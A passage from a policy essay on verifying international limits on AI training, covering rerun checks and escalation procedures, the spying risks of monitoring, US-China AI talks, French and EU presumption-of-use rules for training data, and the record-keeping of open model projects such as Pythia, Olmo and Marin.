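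The rule on missing data puts the entire risk of a lost file on the data centre. That may be fair for network traffic if the data centre can easily keep two copies. A verifier is likely to request only a small part of the traffic soon, but the data centre can't know which part, so in practice it has to copy everything. The rule also depends heavily on how long the data centre must keep its records, and the draft says only that it keeps them for as long as needed. Until May 2026, an American directive required federal civilian agencies at its highest security level to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. A verifier that wants to check May's traffic in August would need data more than a thousand hours old. The draft also doesn't say whether a failed challenge is itself a violation of the agreement.

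When the data does exist, the parties can often work out why a rerun failed. Suppose tests at honest data centres show that one check in 10,000 fails because of a random hardware fault. A verifier that makes 3,000 checks a day should see about two such failures a week. Six failures in one day would happen by chance less than once in a million days.

A burst of failures could still come from a software error or cheating, but the data centre can test an innocent explanation. For example, if the manifest names the wrong software version, a rerun with the right one should reproduce the recorded output exactly. A cheater would have to find false settings that give the same output, which should be extremely difficult.

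A cheat could also try to keep its forbidden work within the normal rate of faults. With these figures, it would have to limit that work to roughly one workload in 10,000, which is about what 20 chips can do in a company with 200,000 chips.

Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure that requires more disclosure at each level, but leaves the content of the investigation open. One possible version would be:

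1. Repeat the check on different machines. The verifier learns only whether the second result matched.
2. Give the data centre a week to correct its settings or software versions, with a limited number of attempts.
3. Check several hundred more workloads from the same servers and dates.
4. Inspect the servers and repair records, and interview the staff.
5. Let a panel that neither side controls decide on the cause.
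6. Impose consequences in proportion to the finding. Daley suggests more intensive inspections, or suspending access to each other's markets.

Most hardware faults and simple software errors would end at the first or second level, before the data centre had to reveal anything sensitive.

Cankaya also wants the procedure to end reliably with a finding of either technical error or malice. This seems too demanding, because the operator may have scrapped the faulty server, or two explanations may fit the evidence equally well. The panel would need a third finding, that the cause is unknown, and the agreement would have to state who loses in that case. One solution would be to add the affected chip-hours to the operator's unexplained total. A single unsolved case would then do the operator little harm, but hundreds would eventually leave it unable to show that the total was too small for a forbidden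 run.

The procedure may also be too slow, since a developer under investigation could finish training and copy the model before the panel meets. Daley remarks that a system that detects a run this late provides information but no warning. The agreement could require the developer to pause the run from the third level onwards, though some honest developers would then lose weeks of computing time because of a faulty memory chip.

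The verifier can abuse the procedure as well. It could make its cluster return a result that disagrees whenever the data contains something of interest, such as a request from the navy. Each such fault can leak one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The parties therefore have to limit the number of faults and treat a verifier that exceeds the limit as a suspect too.

### Better monitoring as better spying

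In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites, where they could also spy. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests. Daley tells this story because an AI agreement could fail in the same way.

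To find out whether a training run was below the limit, a verifier may ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. From the answers, it would also learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its computing power and which data centres that state uses for military work. Even a series of monthly totals may show how often a developer starts new experiments, especially if an analyst compares them with satellite images and job advertisements.

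Better AI makes this worse because it improves the analysis of old data as well as new. A state has to consider what its rival might learn in ten years from a report submitted today. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying provides less data, leaving its rival less certain that it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A more powerful monitoring system can therefore make agreement harder.

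Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify exactly what the inspector received. He admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state.

Cankaya's system tries to limit what the verifier learns. It keeps the data on site and gives the data centre a copy of everything the verifier receives. It also forwards signals in batches or at random times, so that their timing reveals little. Baker and colleagues would monitor only large-scale work, so most computer users would not be monitored.

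*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to reveal even less. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text, so the groups can still answer users' requests, but these connections can't efficiently carry the gradients for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the cables, but wouldn't have to see any code. This works only for data centres that have given up large training runs.

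These are good answers to the fear that an inspector will steal a model, but weaker answers to Daley's concern about indirect inference. In Cankaya's system, for example, a busy data centre sends more hashes than an idle one unless the tap also sends meaningless hashes to keep the rate constant.

The two also disagree about letting the verifier re-examine old records with better software. Cankaya sees this as an advantage, because a cheat can't predict what future software will detect, while Daley sees it as a reason for states to hold back data. Cankaya's design reduces the danger because the records stay with their owner and only agreed results leave the building. The parties would still have to negotiate over each new program and what its results might reveal.

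Secrecy also helps little when the declaration itself is sensitive. An advance declaration tells a rival when a large training run will begin. If both states mainly want to avoid surprises, this warning is the purpose of the agreement. But a state that expects a short lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival. Daley concedes that monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

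Joint tests could at least establish what a system detects and what it leaks before governments commit to a position. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for the nuclear test ban, and some of its concepts became part of the treaty's verification system. Daley thinks a similar group for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles.

### Talks between the United States and China

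The United States and China began regular talks on AI in autumn 2026, but on a much more limited agenda. In late September they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

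Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

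Unlike a duty to declare training, an incident channel lets a government stay silent about everything except incidents. But it may require some of the same groundwork. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff. A system of training declarations would need a similar reporting duty, threshold and staff.

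Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. As of late November 2026, the talks are not known to have produced any duty to declare training runs.

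## European proposals to presume what AI developers do not document

Some European lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof over training records in disputes between private parties, though no treaty does so. A French bill would help authors who suspect that an AI company trained on their books. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, helps people harmed by defective products. Neither measure limits the size of the models a developer may train or the computing power it may use, but they show how a presumption works once drafted as law and what AI companies object to.

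### What the EU's public summary reveals

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data analysis, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. AI developers rely on this exception for training. A novelist who reserved her rights can sue a developer that ignored the reservation, but she first has to prove that the developer used her novel, and only the developer has the records.

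The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Maurel (2026) quotes the European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, his report to the National Assembly on the French bill. For content taken from websites, a developer lists the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

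A developer that copied text from two million domains would list 200,000 of them, and a poet's website with forty poems is very unlikely to be included. A start-up with the same data would list 1,000. Even if a newspaper's domain is listed, its journalists still don't know which articles the developer copied.

The AI Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, including where the data came from and how they obtained it, but they don't have to publish it. The public summary therefore leaves the burden of proof with the rightsholder. A vague summary may frustrate a judge, but no rule requires the judge to presume anything from it.

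### The French bill

In December 2025, six French senators proposed a legal presumption that AI developers have used cultural content. In the memorandum to their bill, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels* (Darcos, Evren and colleagues, 2025), they argue that rightsholders can hardly ever prove that their work was used without full transparency from the developer. Two French ministries had already brought rightsholders and AI companies together for 45 meetings, which ended in November 2025 without an agreement on payment. The presumption was the second step of a three-step plan. If it fails too, the third step is a tax on the revenue AI providers earn in France.

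The French Senate passed the *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) on 8 April 2026. Under its single article, a court in any civil dispute would presume that the provider of an AI model or system used a protected work if one clue about the system's development, deployment or output makes this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it did not use the work.

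Before the vote, the senators had the Conseil d'État review the bill. This is France's highest administrative court, which also advises parliament on draft laws. From the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026) one can work out how a case would run:

1. A novelist finds that a chatbot can recite two pages of her book, and sues the provider.
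2. The court decides whether this makes it plausible that the provider used the book.
3. If so, the court presumes that it did. The provider may bring whatever evidence it has to the contrary, and may ask the court to appoint an expert.
4. A provider that can't disprove the use may still argue that the use was legal. The court then considers whether the use counts as copying, whether the provider had lawful access, whether the novelist had reserved her rights, and whether the exception would harm her legitimate interests.
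5. The provider has infringed her copyright only if this defence fails as well.

The court thus presumes only use, so a provider that loses at step 3 may still win at step 4. A pending case could make that more likely. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception covers training a chatbot on press articles. According to Maurel, the answer could come in early 2027.

A clue that a model was trained on a work, such as the model reciting two pages of it, triggers the presumption even if the provider has kept complete records. A provider that has deleted every list of its training data faces no presumption until someone finds such a clue. Records matter at step 3, where a provider that kept them can show them to the court.

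The presumption gives providers a reason to keep records, but also a reason to suppress clues about what they trained on. A provider could filter its model's answers so that they never reproduce more than a sentence from any book. The filter would protect publishers against copied text in the output but make it harder for them to show that a book was in the training data.

### How strong a clue has to be

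The senators and their advisers give a wide range of examples. A model might reproduce passages of a work, produce something that resembles it, or write in the author's style. Darcos and colleagues even include a model that analyzes the work. The Conseil d'État adds technical studies, scientific articles, the provider's public statements, and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits.

American courts could supply many of these clues, because they can order companies to hand over internal documents. Maurel points to US litigation that revealed Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. He thinks proof that a developer used such libraries should be enough to raise the presumption for a French author. The evidence would be stronger if the author's book was in one of them.

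These clues differ greatly in strength. The calculation used for Iraq's missing records shows why, again with invented numbers. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model's training data included a certain novel.

- If 90 percent of models trained on the novel can imitate its author's style, and 60 percent of other models can too, a good imitation raises the chance only to 60 percent.
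- If 20 percent of models trained on the novel can recite a full page, and 0.5 percent of other models can, a recited page raises it to about 98 percent.

Many models will have learned a famous author's style from reviews, imitations and quotations. Under the bill, a judge could still accept a model's imitation of that style as a sufficient clue that it was trained on the author's works, because "plausible" is a low standard.

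*IA et droit d'auteur* (Bouhadjera, 2026) reports that Prisca Thevenot, a member of the National Assembly, tried to raise the standard to a body of "concordant and serious" clues. Maurel objected that this would again make proof too hard for authors. Her version would also have added fairly little to existing law, because French judges may already infer facts from evidence that is serious, precise and concordant. A better compromise might have been to accept a single clue but require that it point to the particular work. A page reproduced verbatim in a model's output would meet that requirement, but a general resemblance of style usually would not.

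### Proving that a work was not used

AI companies object most to the third step. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, says that proving a work is absent from billions of words would force a company to expose its industrial secrets, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée nationale* (2026). Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) calls such proof impossible and says that requiring it would multiply lawsuits and harm French AI.

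In the Sénat's summary of its work on the bill, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026), the culture committee replies that processing huge amounts of data is these companies' business. Maurel adds that whoever chooses the data should be able to trace it, as in other industries.

Both sides have a point, because the proof has two parts. The first is to search the training data for the novel. If the company has kept the data, this is an ordinary text search, though the expert would have to look for passages instead of comparing hashes. The expert could work on the company's own computers and tell the court only whether the novel was there. The Conseil d'État expects courts to order such examinations in a way that respects trade secrets. This answers much of Mensch's objection, although a company facing hundreds of claims would have to open its archive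 repeatedly.

The second part is to show that the archive contains everything the model was trained on. A dishonest company could remove the novel from its copy of the data before the expert arrives. The French text doesn't address this, but the technical schemes do. The archive would be much more convincing if the company had committed to its data list before training and the expert could rerun a few parts of the training. A training transcript would therefore be useful to an honest company, even though no French law requires one.

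Complete proof may still be impossible. The company may never have had a copy of the novel, but some web pages in its data may have quoted a chapter, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts as using the novel. Or the company may have trained partly on text from another company's model, which was itself trained on the novel.

How much missing records hurt a provider depends on whether "burden of proof" means the duty to produce evidence or the duty to persuade. On a plain reading of the Senate's text, a provider that leaves the court undecided loses on the question of use. The Conseil d'État describes a milder rule, in which neither side bears the burden absolutely and the judge weighs all the evidence from both. A court could follow either reading, so companies can't yet know how much proof would be enough.

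The Senate also wants the presumption to apply to lawsuits already under way. Some of those lawsuits must concern models trained before anyone had proposed such a rule, when developers had less reason to keep a searchable archive.

### Other objections

Afnum, an association of French digital companies, complains that rightsholders could sue any developer, distributor or professional user, whatever its actual role. This looks exaggerated, since the Senate's text names only providers of models and systems. But a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model may count as the provider of a system, and it will have no training records. The Conseil d'État answers that the small company can bring the model's developer into the lawsuit and pass the liability on, in full if necessary. That should work if the developer is in France, but it will be slower if the developer is in another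 country and won't cooperate.

Others say that France shouldn't act alone. *Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026), which proposes deleting the bill's only article, adopts the French bar council's argument that European law already harmonises this field. The Conseil d'État disagrees because EU law defines infringement, but member states decide how parties prove facts in their own courts. It also suggested replacing "exploited" with "used", because exploitation is close to copying, a concept that only EU law may define.

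The presumption would apply to foreign companies too, which may limit the harm to French ones. The Conseil d'État expects French courts to use it for damage in France, wherever the provider is based or trained the model. But foreign companies could withdraw from the French market, which Mistral, a French company, could hardly do.

Mensch would rather have every AI provider that does business in Europe pay a share of its revenue into a fund for European culture. Nobody would then have to prove anything about training data. His idea resembles the tax the senators plan as their third step, except that theirs would apply to revenue earned in France. A levy makes sense if the aim is to pay authors, but it would not help enforce a limit on training, because a payment doesn't undo a forbidden training run.

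### The bill in the National Assembly

The Senate adopted the bill unanimously. The National Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June 2026 by 29 votes to 8, according to CNews' *IA générative* (2026). Thevenot feared that it would penalise France's leading companies. Roger Chudeau of the far-right Rassemblement National expected it to be as ineffective as the Maginot Line.

The Darcos bill has never reached a vote of the full National Assembly. Members had filed 110 amendments for a debate planned for 11 June, but it didn't take place. A second attempt followed in November. The committee adopted a compromise amendment on the 18th (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*), but the next day the Assembly was still discussing other bills at midnight, when the sitting had to end. Laure Darcos, the bill's lead author, accused the president's party and the Rassemblement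 National of obstruction.

As of 20 November 2026, the bill had not been rescheduled. If the Assembly passes an amended version, the Senate has to consider it again, and the 2027 presidential election leaves little time. The presumption is therefore not French law, and no court has applied it.

### Presuming use when transparency is missing

The European Parliament has endorsed a design much closer to a rule about missing records. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, which Maurel quotes, it said a lack of full transparency should itself create a rebuttable presumption. If an AI provider or deployer did not disclose what it used, a court would presume that it had used any protected work concerned. The presumption would cover both works used in training and works a model looks up while answering a question. The resolution isn't binding, and the presumption would apply only "under certain conditions",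 which the quoted passage doesn't define.

Other EU countries have at least discussed the idea. Darcos and colleagues mention that it appears in the summary of Denmark's consultation of member states during its presidency of the EU Council.

Under the French bill, a provider with no records would face no presumption of use unless there were clues that it had used a work. Under the Parliament's design, a provider couldn't gain by destroying its records, because doing so would trigger the presumption. But the presumption could be extremely broad. A provider that documented 99 percent of its data and lost the records for the rest would not be fully transparent, and every author in Europe might be able to claim that their work was in the undocumented 1 percent. The conditions would have to limit such claims, for example by restricting the presumption to works that the undocumented part could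 plausibly contain.

The two proposals also differ on the legal effect of presumed use. The Parliament wants it to have all the legal consequences of copyright infringement. This could mean that a court would presume infringement as well, or only that the usual penalties apply once infringement is established. The French bill clearly treats use and infringement as separate questions.

### The Product Liability Directive

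The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive shifts the burden of proof to a defendant who withholds evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes AI systems.

Suppose an AI system that controls a boiler lets it overheat, and the house burns down. Under Article 9, the owner must first present facts and evidence, such as a fire investigator's report, that make the claim plausible. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as the results of its safety tests. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The manufacturer may still rebut that presumption with other evidence.

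The owner also has to prove the damage and show that the defect caused it, though the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. Even when the manufacturer has disclosed everything, the court must presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the owner has shown that a defect is likely.

The duty covers evidence "at its disposal", so the presumption seems to be aimed more at manufacturers who refuse to disclose evidence than at those whose records no longer exist. In a partial exception, the directive also presumes a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules that protect against the damage in question, and its preamble mentions products that lack a logging function required by law. This may be the closest that existing EU law comes to a presumption based on missing records. But it concerns logs of how a product operates, and a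 court deciding a claim over a house fire will rarely need to know which documents a model was trained on.

| Rule | Trigger | What the court presumes | How to rebut it | Trade secrets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | none | nothing | not needed | the summary omits detail | the rightsholder still has to prove use |
| French bill | one clue that makes use plausible | the provider used the work | prove that it did not | an expert examines the data under court rules | damages, if the use was also illegal |
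| European Parliament resolution | lack of full transparency, under certain conditions | the provider used any work concerned | open | open | those the law attaches to infringement |
| Product Liability Directive | failure to disclose relevant evidence | the product was defective | show that it was not | the court can order confidentiality measures | compensation, if damage and cause are also established |

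### What an agreement between states could borrow

Negotiators could adopt a presumption as narrow as the French one. If a developer can't explain a fragment in a chip's log, an inspectorate could presume that an undeclared training run took place, but it would need separate evidence that the run exceeded a limit.

The sequence in the Product Liability Directive also seems worth copying. The accuser shows that its suspicion is plausible, then asks for particular evidence, and the presumption arises only if the accused fails to supply it. A developer would know exactly what it had to produce, such as the transcript for one chip on 12 March, and a rival couldn't demand everything at once.

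Both designs, however, depend on a court. A French judge can decide whether a clue is plausible, order a company to open its archive, appoint a neutral expert, and enforce the judgment against the company's assets. The losing side can appeal, and over the years everyone can learn from the decisions what counts as a sufficient clue. An agreement between the United States and China may have none of this. If China refused to produce a transcript, the United States might have to decide for itself whether its own request had been reasonable. A neutral expert would also be much harder to find.

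Wrongly presuming a violation also has different consequences in a copyright case than under a treaty. The Conseil d'État recommended that the text limit the presumption to civil disputes. A company that wrongly loses a copyright case loses money, which a higher court can return. A state that wrongly finds a treaty violation may resume training large models itself, and no appeal will restore the agreement. The evidence needed to trigger a treaty presumption should therefore probably be stronger than a single plausible clue.

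Some of the missing institutions exist inside each country. Two states could agree to write the same presumption into their national laws and have their own courts apply it to their own companies. Inspectors would check only that the courts do so. This might work reasonably well for private developers in countries with independent courts. It would do very little about a training run that a government carries out in secret, since its courts are unlikely to hear of it.

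## Open and academic model training under a record-keeping rule

A duty to keep training records would also apply to universities and non-profit laboratories. Some already publish most of what an inspector would want to see, because they have few secrets to protect. Their releases show how much of a training transcript a careful developer can keep, and where an honest developer's records are likely to have gaps.

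### Pythia

Pythia is a set of 16 language models that the research group EleutherAI and its partners built for studying how models learn. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023).

For each model they published 154 checkpoints: the initial weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one after every 1,000 steps until the end. They also published the code, the settings, and a script that rebuilds the contents of every batch. The script is necessary because the standard models trained on only about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, and the dataset alone doesn't show which tenth was left out of their training.

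Pythia came with far more checkpoints than other developers offered. Biderman and colleagues compared it with six earlier model families, using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family. GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 had one each, OPT had two, BLOOM had eight and GPT-Neo had 30.

### Olmo 3 and Olmicro

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes the OLMo models. Its Olmo 3 release, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), includes base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, all their intermediate checkpoints, the training code and the logs. It also includes the tokens used to train the base models and the larger pools from which the developers selected them, so a verifier can see what the developers left out as well as what they used.

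Ai2 released its newest suite, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. It follows Pythia's approach and has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Ai2 also published the training data, code, logs and some shorter experiments with the architecture.

Other "fully open" releases may contain much less. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a "complete" model flow, defined as the code, settings, data mixtures and checkpoints from each of six major training stages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists every training dataset with its version and licence, but promises only "major" intermediate checkpoints. If a developer publishes only one checkpoint for all of pretraining, a verifier can't rerun a small part of it.

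### Marin's public training run

Marin, a laboratory that began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its records while it is still training. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) explains that the architecture, data and predicted loss were on GitHub from the start, and that anyone could follow the run on a live dashboard. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) adds that the team publicly predicted the final benchmark score from runs 300 times smaller.

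Pretraining ended on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens, or about 390,000 steps. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) shows the loss at every logged step and marks where the team changed the data mix or the length of the texts.

Marin also publishes its mistakes. Marin's *Tootsie 8B rewarm v1 ("adept-phoenix")*, a log from an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, notes that the final run restarts from an earlier checkpoint because its author had "messed the red one up". *Tootsie 8B dessert v1 ("zircon-badger")* records that a side run used too much of one dataset and accidentally left out many synthetic maths examples. The public can't see one set of charts on the same page because they come from a private project.

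| Release | Data | Checkpoints | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2023 | the dataset and a script that rebuilds every batch | 154 per model | code and settings |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | the tokens used for the base models, and the source pools | all intermediate ones | code and logs |
| Olmicro, 2026 | the training data | 1,707 for five models | code, logs and short architecture experiments |
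| Marin 535B, 2026 | the data recipe | training checkpoints | code, predictions, live loss curve and failed experiments |

### What a verifier would still lack

None of these projects is known to have posted hashes of its checkpoints at fixed intervals during training. Marin's live loss curve partly makes up for this. A verifier could take a checkpoint and the next batch, calculate the loss, and compare it with the value that outsiders saw weeks earlier. But many sets of weights can produce the same loss, so the curve doesn't uniquely identify the weights as a hash would.

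Public model hubs could supply the missing commitments with almost no extra effort. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on adapting models to users' dialects, uses a snapshot hash to identify each model downloaded from the hub Hugging Face. If a developer uploaded checkpoints during the run, the hub's upload log would show that each one existed by the time it was uploaded. If the developer uploaded everything after the run, the log would establish only the release date.

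Some checkpoints may also be incomplete. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, which record the direction and size of recent gradients. A verifier who has the weights but not these averages can't repeat the next training steps accurately. In *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, the GitHub user rahuln reported in February 2025 that the published links for the first OLMo model no longer led to the files containing these averages. The files may only have moved, but a verifier with a deadline would have had the same problem finding them.

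Hardware can be another obstacle to verification. Marin trained its 32-billion-parameter model on Google chips that it could lose to another user at any moment, and finished on an older type. Hall recalls that the team also added a component to the network midway, after the loss had begun to spike. To check the whole run, a verifier would need both types of chip and both versions of the network.

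Checking the largest training runs takes a lot of computation even when everything about them is public. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned computation for Marin's newest model at about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Repeating 1,000 of its 390,000 training steps would take about 80 days on one of the chips in Shavit's example, or about one day on 80 of them.

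A project can publish a perfect record of one model and nothing about the others it trained. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) several times with different settings. If chips logged fragments of weights, as Shavit proposed, the developer would have to explain the fragments from every discarded attempt. Marin's practice of recording all its experiments would be very useful for this.

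### What the records cost

Committing to a checkpoint is cheap, but keeping it is not. A full checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter under a common arrangement: two for the weight the chips compute with, four for a more exact copy, and four for each of Adam's two averages. For a model with one trillion parameters:

| | One checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 32 bytes | 32 kilobytes |
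| Full checkpoints | 14 terabytes | 14 petabytes |

Calculating a hash takes time because the computer has to read the whole file. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor would need almost four hours for 14 terabytes. A thousand machines could each hash their own part in 14 seconds and combine the results in a hash tree. A developer could do this after every thousand training steps without much delay.

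If storage costs $10 per terabyte per month, the 14 petabytes would cost $140,000 a month, or about $1.7 million a year. At that rate, 1,000 checkpoints of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would fill 448 terabytes and cost about $54,000 a year. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost of training that model at $2.75 million, so each year of storage would add about 2 percent. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but a university group might not have the money after its grant ended.

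The training data would take up less space. Eighteen trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 72 terabytes, about as much as five checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model.

An agreement could reduce the cost by letting developers delete unsampled checkpoints, as SciCheck does. If the verifier draws 30 of 1,000 stretches soon after the run, the developer has to keep at most 60 checkpoints, one for each end of each sampled stretch. These take up at most 840 terabytes, compared with 14 petabytes for the full set. But nobody could then check the other stretches if a suspicion arose two years later.

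Choi and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the developer saves fewer checkpoints. When the verifier picks a stretch of training, the developer reruns it and saves new checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks a shorter stretch between those checkpoints, and they repeat this until the stretch is short enough for the verifier to rerun on its own machines. The developer needs less storage but more computing time, and uses that extra time only if somebody asks for a check. Numerical noise would complicate this method.

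### Honest models without a matching record

Many developers fine-tune a model that someone else trained. *Answering in the User's Variety* traces the model Tülu 3 8B through three stages of further training back to Meta's Llama 3.1. Even if the makers of Tülu kept perfect records, their transcript couldn't go back to the random initial weights, because the code and data behind Llama are not public, according to Huxiu. The company behind the coding tool Cursor also built its model on someone else's, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

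**Merged models.** Developers sometimes combine two models, usually by averaging their weights:

$W = \frac{1}{2}(W_A + W_B)$

Ettinger and colleagues trained two versions of their 32-billion-parameter model in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each, and merged them. No training step produces a merged model, so a verifier who expects the last stretch of training to produce the final model will find no match. The developer can fix this by recording the merging formula and the hashes of both parent models. But a hobbyist who merges two models from a public hub may know nothing about how either was trained.

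**Interrupted runs.** Suppose a developer saves full checkpoints every 1,000 steps, posts hashes every 100 steps, and has a crash at step 1,750. The run resumes from step 1,000. By the time it reaches step 1,100 again, rounding differences have slightly changed the weights, so that step now has two different hashes. A cheat who swapped the data at step 1,000 would leave the same pattern. An honest developer should therefore keep the abandoned hashes and label them, and the verifier should rerun segments that follow a restart more often than other segments. Hall says that Marin's system recovers from hardware failures automatically, so it would have to add these labels automatically too.

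Marin's training of its 8-billion-parameter model would have broken a rule that requires the entire data list before the run. The team added better data when it thought time was running out, returned to ordinary data when it got more time, and later added newly available datasets. Marin writes that it had not planned these phases. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) defends such flexibility on the grounds that problems inevitably arise the first time a team trains at a larger scale. Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle these changes. The developer makes a new seed from each new dataset and continues with the resulting data order, provided each dataset is large enough that nobody can search for a convenient order by trial and error. The agreement would only need to require a new declaration before each phase.

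Training logs can be lost when a student leaves, a disk fails, or a web link stops working. Sometimes the logs still exist but nobody has put them together. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) states that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters, is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord. A researcher can work with that, but a verifier would prefer one file in a fixed format that nobody can edit.

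**Deleted data.** A licence for a newspaper archive may require the developer to delete its copies when the licence ends, and a person may demand that the developer delete private information. The developer can usually keep a salted hash of each deleted document. With Choi and colleagues' method, the verifier can recompute the initial weights and the data order from the hashes alone.

Rerunning the training is more difficult. Suppose a developer with a run like Marin's deletes 10,000 documents spread evenly through it. Each stretch of 1,000 steps, which covers 46 billion tokens, loses about 26 documents. A rerun with some tolerance for error would probably still pass, but an exact comparison of hashes would fail in every stretch. If the developer has to delete an entire archive, the verifier should first rerun some of the affected stretches and sign a receipt.

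### How common the gaps are

No known survey measures how often honest developers lose their training records, but some evidence shows what they publish. The 2023 comparison by Biderman and colleagues found that the developers of three prominent model families had released only the final weights. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that another family, Cerebras-GPT, was released without partially trained checkpoints. For *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), researchers needed closely spaced public checkpoints and chose nine models from just four families: Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360.

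Missing base-model data seems to be even more common among developers who build on others' models. Ettinger and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that all leading open benchmarks and algorithms for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers used models with undisclosed pretraining data.

These figures can't give a rate of lost records, because a company that publishes nothing may still have every checkpoint. They do suggest that the rate will depend heavily on what counts as a matching record. If the record has to go back to the random initial weights, almost every model built on Llama will lack one unless Meta supplies its records. If it may start with the hash of a named parent model, a careful student can produce one in an afternoon.

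### What a missing record would imply

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of 10,000 models break a rule, and that 95 percent of those rule-breaking models have no matching record.

| Honest models without a record | Rule-breakers without a record | Honest models without a record, in number | Chance that a missing record means a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 190 | 5,880 | 3 percent |
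| 5 percent | 190 | 490 | 28 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 190 | about 10 | 95 percent |

If 5 percent of honest models lack a record, presuming a violation whenever a record is missing would be wrong in almost three cases out of four. For the presumption to be right nine times out of ten, no more than about one honest model in 460 could lack a record. Records of bank transfers may be that complete, but records of university training runs probably are not.

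The result also depends on how many developers break the rule. If only 0.2 percent do, a model with a missing record has a 66 percent chance of being in violation, even if just one honest model in a thousand lacks a record. Presuming a violation when records are missing would therefore be less reliable under a successful agreement, where few developers cheat.

### Thresholds for computing power

The simplest remedy is to apply the presumption only to large training runs. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token gives rough figures for three of the open models, and Huxiu's figure can stand for the fourth:

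- Pythia 12B: $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations
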